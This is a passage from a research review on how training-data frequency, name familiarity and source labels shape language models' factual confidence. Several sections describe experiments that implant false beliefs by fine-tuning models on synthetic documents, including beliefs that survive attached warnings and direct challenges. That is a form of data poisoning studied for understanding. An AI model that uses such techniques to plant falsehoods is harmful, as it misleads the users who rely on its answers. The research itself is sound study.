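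How often two names appear together in the training data seems to matter more than how often either appears alone. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied about two dozen relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, and tested whether a simple linear formula for each could turn the model's internal representation of the subject into that of the answer. The formula's quality correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared together on average, at 0.66 with the subjects' frequency and at 0.59 with the answers' frequency. In OLMo-7B, the formulas worked almost perfectly once a relation's pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, whether this happened early or late in training.

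These studies can't separate familiarity from support, because frequent facts also tend to have better documentation.

### One fact under different names

Using a different name for an entity changes how familiar the name is but not how well the fact is documented. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* tests 13 models this way on 14,672 facts, asking about each fact using the title of the entity's Wikipedia article and at least one other name that redirects there. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Changing the name can also help, as when the same model named the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one for Pepillo II, another name for the same person.

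All 13 models changed some answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Differences in spelling and punctuation had the least effect, while initialisms such as NYT for *The New York Times* were particularly difficult for the models.

The researchers could count names in the training text of ten of the models. For these, they calculated partial correlations, which measure how two quantities vary together after removing what a third predicts. When a question used an alternative name, accuracy rose with the frequency of that name (partial correlations of 0.03 to 0.11) and, separately, with the frequency of the entity under all its names (0.07 to 0.15). When a question used the standard name, only the entity's total frequency was consistently correlated with accuracy (0.10 to 0.20). Models therefore apply some, but not all, of what they learn about an entity under one name to its other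 names. All these correlations are small, so frequency explains only a little of which facts a model gets right.

The evidence for Guetta's occupation is the same under either name, but low confidence is reasonable if a model hasn't learned that Jack Back is Guetta. In a separate test, Pythia-12B was only modestly good at recognising that two names referred to the same entity. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from a failure to connect the names.

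Reversing a statement avoids this problem. If Ann is Bob's parent, then Bob is Ann's child, and any evidence for one statement is equally evidence for the other. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* reports that OLMo, Llama and Qwen models readily recognise such a fact when its subject is a common name and its object a rare one, but struggle when the order is reversed. The evidence is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the difference.

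### The popularity of wrong answers

All of these experiments measure whether models answer correctly. Ni and colleagues also measured the probability that models assign to their answers. They asked six models for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players, using three question sets that Yuksekgonul and colleagues built from Wikidata in 2023. The models, none newer than 2024, were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

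The models were far too confident. Qwen2.5 32B named the right birthplace for only 7.8% of the players but assigned its answers an average probability of 0.80. GPT-3.5 Turbo named the right director for 94% of the films but got only 35% of the birthplaces right, and its average probability for birthplaces was still 0.79.

Ni and colleagues report that about 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong answers, depending on the question set, were more popular than the correct answer. For the other models, the share ranged from 44% to 79%. They conclude that models that lack the answer tend to give famous names instead, such as a better-known director.

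For films and songs this evidence is weak. If a model answered with a director drawn at random from the other questions, that director would be more popular than the right one about half the time. The five open models did so in 48% to 64% of their errors on films and 44% to 60% of their errors on songs. GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong directors had pages in a median of 5 Wikipedia language editions, against 21 for the correct directors, so its typical mistake was a more obscure name. (A draw from all directors, most of whom are obscure, would set a lower baseline and make the drift look larger.)

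The pattern is much clearer for birthplaces, where 69% to 79% of the open models' wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong cities had a median of 186 language editions, against 75 for the correct ones, and it reused the same cities so often that only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. Every model was also least accurate on this set. More people are born in large cities, so naming one is a sensible guess about an unknown player, but it doesn't justify a probability of 0.79.

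### Confidence in wrong answers

Ni and colleagues compared the model's confidence with the popularity of the entity in the question, the popularity of the model's answer, and how often the two occur together (their co-occurrence count). They used partial rank correlations, which measure the link between confidence and one of these while controlling for the other two. Among wrong answers, they found the following correlations between confidence and the co-occurrence count.

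| Model | Films | Songs | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | 0.46 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.18 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.22 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.22 | 0.25 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.23 | 0.24 | not reported |

For films and songs, every model was more confident in a wrong answer when more Wikipedia documents mentioned it together with the question's subject. For example, a model may confidently name a film's producer as its director. The answer's own popularity had a less consistent effect, raising confidence in wrong directors for the five open models (0.19 to 0.31) but slightly lowering it for GPT-3.5 Turbo (−0.11).

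A correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank, so other factors explain most of why Qwen2.5 32B was more confident in some wrong directors than in others. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on songs, the share is about 43%. Scoring errors could inflate these correlations, because a correct answer missing from the answer key would probably have both high confidence and a high co-occurrence count.

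The link between name popularity and confidence was no weaker in the larger Qwen2.5 models than in the smallest one. Between 7 and 32 billion parameters, accuracy on films rose from 21% to 44%, while the correlation for wrong answers went from 0.20 to 0.23. This comparison covers only one model family, and the models tested are much smaller than the largest ones available.

The link disappears for birthplaces. Ni and colleagues left the Qwen2.5 models out of this analysis because they got fewer than 8% of the answers right, and in the other three models the correlation is close to zero or negative. They attribute this to how little the measures vary. A player and a city typically share only one to three Wikipedia documents whether the answer is right or wrong, and nearly all the cities that models name are famous. Models did tend to be more confident in a wrong birthplace when the player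 was more famous (correlations of 0.16 to 0.17), perhaps because they have internal signals that a name is known. Familiarity with the person in the question may therefore raise confidence in an answer that has no particular connection to that person.

### Correcting confidence with popularity

Ni and colleagues then used popularity to correct the models' confidence. They trained a small neural network on half of the questions to predict whether an answer was right, using the answer probability and the three popularity measures. On the other half, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254 and ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

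Most of that improvement comes from correcting overconfidence, not from popularity. The models' probabilities were consistently far too high, and any method that learns how often answers at a given probability are right will lower them. Ni and colleagues tested this by training the same network without popularity. They also tried isotonic regression, a standard method that fits a rising curve from raw confidence to accuracy. The last column of the table shows how often a simple cut-off on the resulting confidence correctly sorted answers into right and wrong.

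| Method | ECE | AUROC | Answers sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, unchanged | 0.356 | 0.839 | 77.1% |
| Isotonic regression, no popularity | 0.038 | 0.837 | 77.1% |
| Neural network, no popularity | 0.052 | 0.840 | 77.1% |
| Neural network with co-occurrence count | 0.050 | 0.877 | 82.6% |

Isotonic regression achieved a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the network with popularity. It also lowered average confidence in wrong answers to 0.305, a drop that was about 90% of the full reduction. But rescaling confidence hardly changes how answers rank, whereas adding popularity does, and it raised AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877.

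For these tests, the researchers equalized the numbers of right and wrong answers by discarding some answers from models that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With the original proportions, the count improved AUROC by about the same amount, from 0.835 to 0.876, but slightly worsened ECE, from 0.031 to 0.041. The count helped less when a network was trained on one set of questions and tested on another, raising AUROC from 0.828 to 0.845.

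### Why popularity both misleads and helps

Co-occurrence counts can help detect mistakes, even though high counts go with confident mistakes, because only a minority of wrong answers have high counts. When Llama 3 8B named film directors, its correct answers appeared with the film in a median of 11 Wikipedia documents, and its wrong answers in a median of zero.

Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers have high popularity counts, and 54 of those are right, while only 4 of the other 40 are right. Someone who trusted every answer with a high count and rejected the rest would judge 90 of the 100 correctly. Popularity is therefore a good guide on average, but in the ten cases where familiarity and truth diverge, it would lead them to trust six false answers and reject four true ones.

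The co-occurrence count alone sorted 87.6% of film answers correctly, compared with 81.9% for the models' own probabilities. On birthplaces, where nearly all the counts are tiny, the figures were 62.0% and 68.7%. Ni and colleagues also found that among film answers with similar confidence, the correct ones had higher counts on average, so the models' confidence did not fully reflect the information in the counts. The correction ties confidence more closely to how often two names appear together, which would make a model more confident in a popular falsehood.

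But the count may also partly measure the evidence for a claim. Ni and colleagues take the count from Wikipedia and the correct answers from Wikidata, and they describe Wikipedia as Wikidata's main high-quality source. A film and its director often appear in the same document because that document records who directed the film. A count from unedited web text, where copied errors add to the total, might predict correctness less well.

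The researchers also asked the models to estimate popularity. When the network used these estimates for all three measures, it sorted 79.0% of answers correctly, compared with 83.7% with the external counts. Mozafari and colleagues found that OLMo models' judgments of an entity's popularity followed its frequency in their training text more closely than they followed its Wikipedia pageviews, especially when the models compared two entities.

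### Popular options in multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions let researchers vary the popularity of the wrong answers without changing the question. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 22 open models of up to 32 billion parameters on 12,210 questions in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers scored the popularity of each answer by its Wikipedia pageviews. They built several versions of every question, each with the correct answer and three wrong ones. One version used random wrong answers. The "Popular Trap" version used the three most popular wrong answers, all more popular than the correct one. In the reverse version, all three were less popular than the correct answer.

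When they grouped the models' choices by popularity, average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 in every group, while accuracy fell from 0.45 in the least popular group to 0.03 in the most popular. They interpret this as a sign that familiarity keeps confidence high even when accuracy falls.

Much of the fall in accuracy comes from how the researchers built the groups. The appendix gives the breakdown for the Popular Trap, where the correct answer is always the least popular option. The researchers rescaled popularity within each question so that the top option always scores 1, and the most popular group contains choices that score above 0.7. Suppose a question has wrong options that score 1, 0.9 and 0.8 and a correct answer that scores 0.2. Someone who picks at random, with a confidence of 0.25 every time, will be wrong whenever their pick falls in the popular group and right whenever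 it falls in the unpopular one. Accuracy is therefore much lower in the popular group even though the person has no preference for popular options.

The same problem affects other results from this version. Abdallah and colleagues report that when models erred on questions they could answer without options, 99.8% of the errors went to an option more popular than the correct one, but every wrong option in this version was chosen to be more popular. They also report a strong negative correlation between popularity and correctness, but Gemma 3 1B had a correlation of −0.92 on one set of questions while scoring 24.8%, about what guessing would give.

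A fairer test is whether accuracy drops when the wrong options become more popular, and on average it didn't. Across all models and question sets, accuracy was 42.5% with random wrong options, 43.8% in the trap and 43.3% in the reverse version. On EntityQuestions, the source of 9,584 of the questions, the 22 models did better in the trap, averaging 51.0%, against 44.9% with random options and 44.6% in the reverse version. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that famous names can be easier to rule out because they often have little to do with the question. If so, models could still favor famous names, but the easier options would hide the effect. The reverse version is also a weaker contrast than it sounds, because the researchers used random options whenever they had too few unpopular ones.

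They point out that about 29% of the errors in the trap were on questions that the same model answered correctly in reverse, and take this as proof that the models knew the answer. But on EntityQuestions, 14.2% of answers were wrong in the trap and right in reverse, while the two accuracies imply that about 20.6% were right in the trap and wrong in reverse. Changing the wrong options evidently changes many answers, whether or not the new options are famous.

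On EntityQuestions, 21 of the 22 models were less confident in the trap version when they chose a more popular option. In the reverse version, where the most popular option is correct, all 22 were more confident when they chose a more popular option. With random options, the correlation between confidence and popularity was close to zero, between −0.12 and 0.05. Confidence thus followed correctness, and its correlation with popularity changed sign depending on whether the popular option was correct.

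One version gives cleaner evidence that models favor famous names. Its correct answer is "None of the above", and the three wrong options are one very popular name and two obscure ones. Models picked the popular name 34% of the time and the correct answer 11% of the time. They picked the two obscure names the remaining 55% of the time, or about 27% each, which suggests a modest preference for the famous one. Plausibility may explain part of this preference, since GPT-4o rated popular wrong answers as slightly more plausible.

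Abdallah and colleagues also propose a correction that lowers the probability of popular options. It raised average accuracy in the trap from 43.8% to 75.8%, but the correct answer there is always the least popular option, so always picking that option would score 100%. The correction raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points with random wrong options and by 2.5 points in the reverse version.

### Tests on larger and newer models

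Results from the larger commercial models in the same study are better evidence that models favor popular options. On 874 questions that require combining several facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% with random wrong options, 58.7% in the trap and 67.3% in reverse. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6%, respectively. The reasoning model o1-mini fell from 70.1% to 64.5% in the trap. These models answered the same questions less accurately in the trap, which its construction doesn't guarantee. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, went from 44.9% to 45.5%. The researchers recorded only which option the commercial models chose, so the results don't show whether the models were confident in the popular options.

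*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also tests recall, comparing facts from the most and least viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. It finds that frontier models encode rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but are much worse at recalling the rare ones without step-by-step reasoning. If that is right, a model may have low confidence in an obscure fact it has learned because the fact is hard to recall.

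Frontier models still depend on names. In *ShadowBench* (2026), hiding the names of lesser-known entities in entertainment reduced accuracy by 20.6% for GPT-5.4 and 16.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These were each model's largest drops, although both could recall much about such entities when the question named them.

When sources give several accounts of a rare fact, the best models can nearly always recall at least one. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 could give all of the accounts only 50% to 52% of the time. A user who receives one answer may therefore not learn that the sources disagree. The test measures only which accounts a model can recall, so it doesn't show whether the missing ones are less common or less well supported.

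Models are not always more accurate about more popular entities. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measures popularity by the number of statements Wikidata holds about an entity, with 200 entities in each of three groups. From the least to the most popular group, the share of known facts that GPT-5.4 gave rose from 34% to 47%, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62%. For DeepSeek V3.2, both shares rose, with correct statements going from 37% to 48%. GPT-5.4 may make claims more readily about familiar subjects, but testing this would require measuring its confidence in those claims.

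### From correlation to cause

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. To show that frequency causes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the frequencies and retrain the model. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, did this for questions about which of two entities is larger, richer or older.

Choosing the more familiar name is often a good strategy on questions about which of two items is larger. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) finds that in most of its sets of comparisons, the more popular item is the larger one well over half the time. For atoms, this is true only 24% of the time, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are the best known. The strategy also fails for France and Brazil, because OLMo-2's training text mentions France about three times as often as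 Brazil, but Brazil is about fifteen times larger.

Chan and colleagues trained small models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with a few correctly answered comparisons. At many points during training, they tested how well the frequency of the names, their order in the question and the true values predicted a model's choices. At first the models mostly chose the more frequent name. Later they favoured whichever name came first or last, and with enough example comparisons they then learned the correct answers.

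The researchers then selected training passages so that every country appeared about equally often. The early preference for frequent names became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they also evened out the example comparisons. The models also learned the correct answers sooner. These results are direct evidence that uneven frequencies in training text cause a preference for familiar names. The intervention didn't completely isolate frequency, because evening out the mentions of countries also changes the topics the text covers.

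OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on natural text, went through the same early stages. At the first available checkpoint of the largest model, name frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine that ask for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. By the end of training, other strategies had largely replaced choosing the more frequent name, but the small models were still more accurate late in training when that name was correct. Chan and colleagues did not alter the training text of the larger models, so their evidence about frequency in those models is only correlational. They also measured which name a model chose, so their results don't show whether changing the frequencies would change its confidence in a wrong answer.

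## Whether training keeps track of sources and warnings

Documents often include signs of how far to trust them. Reporters name their sources, publishers label novels as fiction, and fact-checkers quote rumours to deny them. If a model learned these signs along with the claims, it could be less confident in a claim that appears often but only in unreliable text.

Researchers mostly test this by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of documents after its original training, called pretraining. They can control what the new documents say about a claim much more easily than they could in pretraining.

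### False claims with warnings attached

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, made up six false claims, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. They generated varied documents that presented each claim as true, then added several sentences before and after each document warning readers that the story was fabricated and that they should not believe it. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on the documents for each claim.

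The study measured belief by asking a model 50 questions about each claim and counting the answers that treated it as true. The questions were of four types, including some designed to reveal whether the model was merely repeating the claim. The resulting share of answers does not measure the model's confidence in any one answer.

Before fine-tuning, average belief was 2.5%. It rose to 92.4% after training on documents without warnings and to 88.6% after training on documents with them, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase. Belief was about as high when the researchers also put a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. They found the same effect in GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller Qwen model.

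The models could understand the warnings. When the researchers placed the same documents in the prompt instead of training the models on them, the belief rate was only 15.3%.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) had reported a similar result for warnings, such as those against using vulnerable code. Models reproduced the flagged content 76.7% of the time after training with warnings and 83.3% after training without them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

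### Which denials work

Mayne and colleagues then tried stronger denials. When the documents also said what really happened, for example that Noah Lyles won the race, belief fell to 39.9%. It remained highest for the more plausible claims.

Putting the denial inside the sentence worked much better. The researchers wrote new documents that described two of the claims as myths, in sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Belief was 0% for one claim and 7% for the other, that an invented man called Brennan Holloway works as a dentist. The model denied this in open-ended answers but still wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank. Excluding words related to dentistry from the loss reduced belief to 1.6%, which suggests that the 7% came from the name and the profession often appearing together.

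Training makes the words "Ed Sheeran won" more probable even when the document has a separate warning about them, because the words are still there. If the sentence itself contains the denial, training makes "did not win" more probable instead.

Other labels were no better than warnings at preventing belief. The researchers tested four alternatives on the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, including labels that called the claim fictional, attributed it to an unreliable source or gave it a 3% probability of being true. Average belief rose from 12.0% to above 97% with every label.

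### Why the models come to believe the claim

A model can learn to predict these documents by learning that Sheeran won, in which case it will also say so when a user asks. Or it can learn only that documents with such warnings describe him as the winner, which need not change its answers to users.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model can learn the documents without believing them, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They fine-tuned a model on the warned documents together with the original model's answers to 150 questions, which denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model learned to predict the documents while still denying the claim to users. Its average loss on warned documents it had not seen fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as without the added answers. When the researchers continued training on the documents alone, the model's belief in the eruption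 quickly rose.

The loss was equally low with and without the false belief, so it can't explain why the model came to believe the claim. Mayne and colleagues attribute the belief to a bias in how models learn, which makes treating a claim as true the more stable solution. They did not investigate where the bias comes from.

In a short unpublished test, the researchers put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, excluded that paragraph from the loss, and trained the model to write the same documents in reply. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, presumably because it could copy the claim from the message without having to store it.

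### Whether the same happens in pretraining

Critics of this result point out that models rarely mistake fictional people for real ones, even though pretraining includes a lot of fiction. Varied text also contains true claims that contradict the false ones. A model that always named Sheeran as the winner would predict ordinary reports of the race badly, so training would push it to distinguish those reports from text containing the false claim. Fine-tuning on one claim at a time provides much less of this pressure.

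Mayne and colleagues reply that familiar fiction is a poor test, because many documents describe Harry Potter as a character in books and films. They also mention an unpublished experiment in which half of the documents supported a claim and half denied it, with the denial in the same sentence as the claim. For the more far-fetched claims, belief after training was close to zero. Pretraining may therefore protect models from a false claim by supplying plenty of text that contradicts it, even if they learn little from warnings.

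The researchers looked for natural examples in retracted scientific papers, which often have a retraction notice at the top but are otherwise unchanged. In rough early tests, some models repeated a paper's findings when asked about its subject, but said the paper had been retracted when asked about the paper itself. This looks like the same effect, but the training text may also have included copies of the paper from before the retraction and articles that discussed its findings.

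Models can also treat an unlabeled claim as fiction. One of the researchers trained Kimi K2.5 on documents about a magnitude 9 earthquake that supposedly destroyed San Francisco in 2023. In its reasoning, the model often recalled the earthquake and then dismissed it as the plot of a film. Adding warnings to the documents did not make this noticeably more common. The researcher now thinks the training changed the model too little, so the model may have responded this way because it had only half learned the claim.

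Critics also suspected that the result came from the fine-tuning method, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Changing the number of added parameters made little difference, but the researchers did not try training the whole model. They agree that gentler training on more varied text could give a different result.

### Learning which sources to trust

Other experiments suggest that models can learn to take more information from some sources than from others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) used two random six-character strings, called tags, to stand for a reliable and an unreliable source. The strings had no prior meaning, so any difference in how the model treated them had to come from the experiment.

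The researchers used 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, and replaced most of the names with random aliases. A definition consists of a tag, an alias and a name, so "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that, according to the source "qwerty", xyz is Cleopatra. They then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, in two stages:

1. The model trains on definitions and, as separate documents, on questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag match the answers: if xyz is Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did is "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never match. If one of them states that abc is Socrates, the answers about abc fit somebody else.
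2. The model trains only on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. There are no questions, so only the tag can indicate whether a definition is right.

The researchers then asked about the new aliases, counting an answer as correct if it was true of the person named in the definition. The model did better on aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, and the model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from new text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned how to learn without a training method designed to teach it that.

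The effect was small on questions about a person's life and larger when the researchers asked for the name behind an alias. It grew as the tags became more reliable in the first stage and disappeared when they were right only half the time. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters, and the researchers reproduced it in GPT-Neo, Llama 2 and T5.

In one control, when asked for names, the model did even better on aliases defined with a third tag it had never seen than on those defined with the reliable tag. It may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one, though Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this result. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did best on aliases defined with the reliable tag.

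### Whether the model remembers the source

A model could use source information by storing every definition with its tag and checking the tag when it answers, or by learning less from unreliable definitions during training.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell which tag had accompanied an alias. With the standard word order, the probe did no better than guessing. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag in the definition, so a model can store the tag. But under the standard order, the source seems to have influenced what the model learned without leaving an accessible record. Such a model could be less accurate about claims from an unreliable source and still be unable to identify where any of them came from.

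Before the second stage began, the researchers also computed how training on each new definition would change the model, and how training on the matching answers would change it. The two changes pointed in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag, so learning that definition should also improve the answers. The researchers do not know why the directions are more similar in this case.

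### Reliable means consistent with other text

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested source reliability with names that look more like ordinary citations. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting accounts of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions without a source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. They then asked the model about the remaining 20.

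When the unattributed descriptions always agreed with TechNews, the model gave TechNews's account of the new chatbots 98% of the time. The rate was 100% when the descriptions agreed with TechNews in 90% of cases, 92% when they agreed in 75%, and 60% when neither outlet was more reliable. The researchers recorded only which account the model gave, so these figures do not show whether it was less confident when TechNews was right in only 75% of cases.

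In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that models already prefer some kinds of text before any such training. They wrote two conflicting biographies for each of 1,000 fictional people, each in a different style, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on both equally often. The model gave the newspaper-style version more probability than the novel-style version in 63.9% of comparisons. It also favored newspapers over social media posts in 60.7%, and correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 59.5%. The preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong when the test sentences themselves read like a novel, so the model was not simply matching styles.

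Li and colleagues propose that models favour features of text that tends to agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they added biographies of some people in a neutral style, supporting one version or the other, and checked which version the model favoured for everyone else. The preference for newspapers disappeared when both styles had equal support and reversed when the novels had nine times as much. They got similar results with invented newspaper names. Models also learned to prefer one range of volume numbers of the same publication, which requires comparing each number with 1,000.

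In all three experiments, sources are favored for agreeing with other documents, which isn't the same as being reliable. If nine sites copy a false story from a tenth, the tenth will look reliable by this standard, and a model may then give its other stories more weight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead models in this way. Familiarity with one claim can therefore raise a model's confidence in other claims from the same source.

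### Reconciling the two results

In the tag experiments, the tags changed how much the model learned from a document, but the model still learned from unreliable sources. In the first stage, the false definitions slightly reduced accuracy, so the model absorbed them to some extent even though they made the answers harder to predict. Repeating the same false claim in many documents could outweigh the effect of the tags.

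A definition's tag also predicted whether the definition would help with other training documents, whereas in *Negation Neglect* nothing outside the warned documents depended on whether the model heeded the warning. Mayne and colleagues suspect that models have rarely seen documents annotated this way and so have not learned to use the annotations. They suggest pretraining a model on warned documents about many claims, along with documents that consistently describe those claims as false, and then testing it on new claims. A small version of this experiment gave mixed or negative results.

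A larger version might do better, since models can need many examples to learn what a marker means. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then gave the model prompts with new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, the original model treated the new fact as its own knowledge in 9% of answers, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The tag marked facts to be accepted, and the fact was still in the prompt when the model answered, so it is unclear whether a marker for falsehood would work as well in ordinary training.

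Source labels may also matter only when sources disagree. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on documents that all supported the same false claim. Belief in the claim was about the same whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, fictional ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. In the experiments by Li and by Berglund, by contrast, every claim had a competing claim from another source.

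A decisive test would combine the two designs by attaching warnings to some claims but not others, including independent text that confirms the warnings, and varying how often each claim appears. If models then learned to discount new claims carrying the same warning, their earlier neglect of warnings would be due to a lack of training evidence that the warnings were reliable. If they still treated those claims as true, the bias towards treating claims as true would have to have a more basic cause.

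### How deeply models hold implanted claims

A model could repeat a claim without relying on it for anything else, so Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements.

Researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, including articles, textbook passages and academic papers, all describing a world in which the claim was true. All the documents for a claim were based on the same description of that world, so they amount to one source of evidence. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

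One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The fine-tuned model used the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs could change to match. Telling models that they had just been trained on something false and asking them to answer from first principles lowered their belief only slightly. In a test with Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking made almost no difference, even though its reasoning sometimes mentioned that 350°F is the usual advice.

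Implanted claims were more fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law to physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to find errors in a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed every one about events after the model's original training and three of the five about recent events before it. Little or no earlier training text contradicted the claims in these two groups.

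The probability the original model gave a false claim in multiple-choice questions predicted how well the training would work, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most measures. Its ratings of the claims' plausibility, on a scale of one to ten, predicted this less well. Belief usually appeared after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims needed the most documents.

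With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, training on more kinds of document hardly changed models' answers to direct questions, but made them much more likely to apply the claim in related reasoning. Testing a model only with direct questions could therefore underestimate how much the claim affects its reasoning.

Training can also make a model's written answers conflict with its probabilities. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The model then gave wrong answers to new questions, but when it had to choose between listed options, it still assigned more probability to the true one. After such training, a reader would judge the model's confidence differently from its written answers than from its probabilities.

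The way the training text presents a falsehood affects this gap. For 12 recent events, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had a model write two sets of training answers asserting the same false outcome. For the first set, they told the model to assert the outcome and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which it had happened. They removed these instructions before training. Probes showed that training on the second set usually led the model to represent the false outcome as truer than the real one, while training on the first more often left the original belief in place.

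Training a model on one falsehood can also affect its unrelated knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger asked Qwen3-8B, and versions of it fine-tuned on a single false fact, whether names were real or fictional. They then compared the average probability of "real" for real names with that for invented names. The difference was smaller in the fine-tuned models than in the original, so fine-tuning had made them worse at telling real things from invented ones.

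### How belief changes with the share of false text

Slocum and colleagues supplied only documents that supported the false claim. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) mixed true and false versions of each claim in controlled proportions. They continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-established facts. One fact was that hockey players hit a puck; the false version said they hit a ball. Both versions appeared in several styles, from social media posts to academic prose, so the style of a passage did not indicate whether it was true.

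| False share of the training text | Answers giving the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

Another 25% to 35% of answers typically matched neither version. Of the rest, roughly 7% to 14% were false when a tenth of the text was false, and 36% to 51% were false when half of it was. False answers were about as common as false text, so what the models had learned earlier favored true answers only modestly at best. The share of answers that matched neither version hardly changed as false text increased, so the models mostly replaced true answers with false ones instead of becoming hesitant.

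On an individual fact, a model would keep preferring the true answer through much of the training and then switch to the false one within a short period. When all the text was false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. The switch came at different times for different facts, which may be why the overall share of false answers rose with the proportion of false text even though each switch was abrupt.

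The proportions were the only clue the models had, much as in Krestnikov's experiments with consistent errors, whereas ordinary training text offers others. Churina and colleagues did not test models above 7 billion parameters. The models shifted further towards the false version for common, concrete facts than for specialised facts or those tied to a particular time.

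## Where stated confidence comes from

The experiments on training text mostly measured which claims a model gives and how much probability it assigns to them. Stated confidence is a separate output, and researchers have partly traced how a familiar name affects the number a model states.

### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features inside language models that indicate whether the model recognises the subject of a question. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activity into many features, each active on only a few kinds of input. Some features were active when the model could recall facts about the athlete or film in the prompt, and others when it could not.

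Ferrando and colleagues then altered these features directly. They could make chat models refuse questions about entities the models knew, or invent details about entities the models would otherwise have declined to discuss. The "unknown" features disrupt attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, so facts about the entity no longer reach the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. The researchers found the features in a base model, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat version, so chat training seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism.

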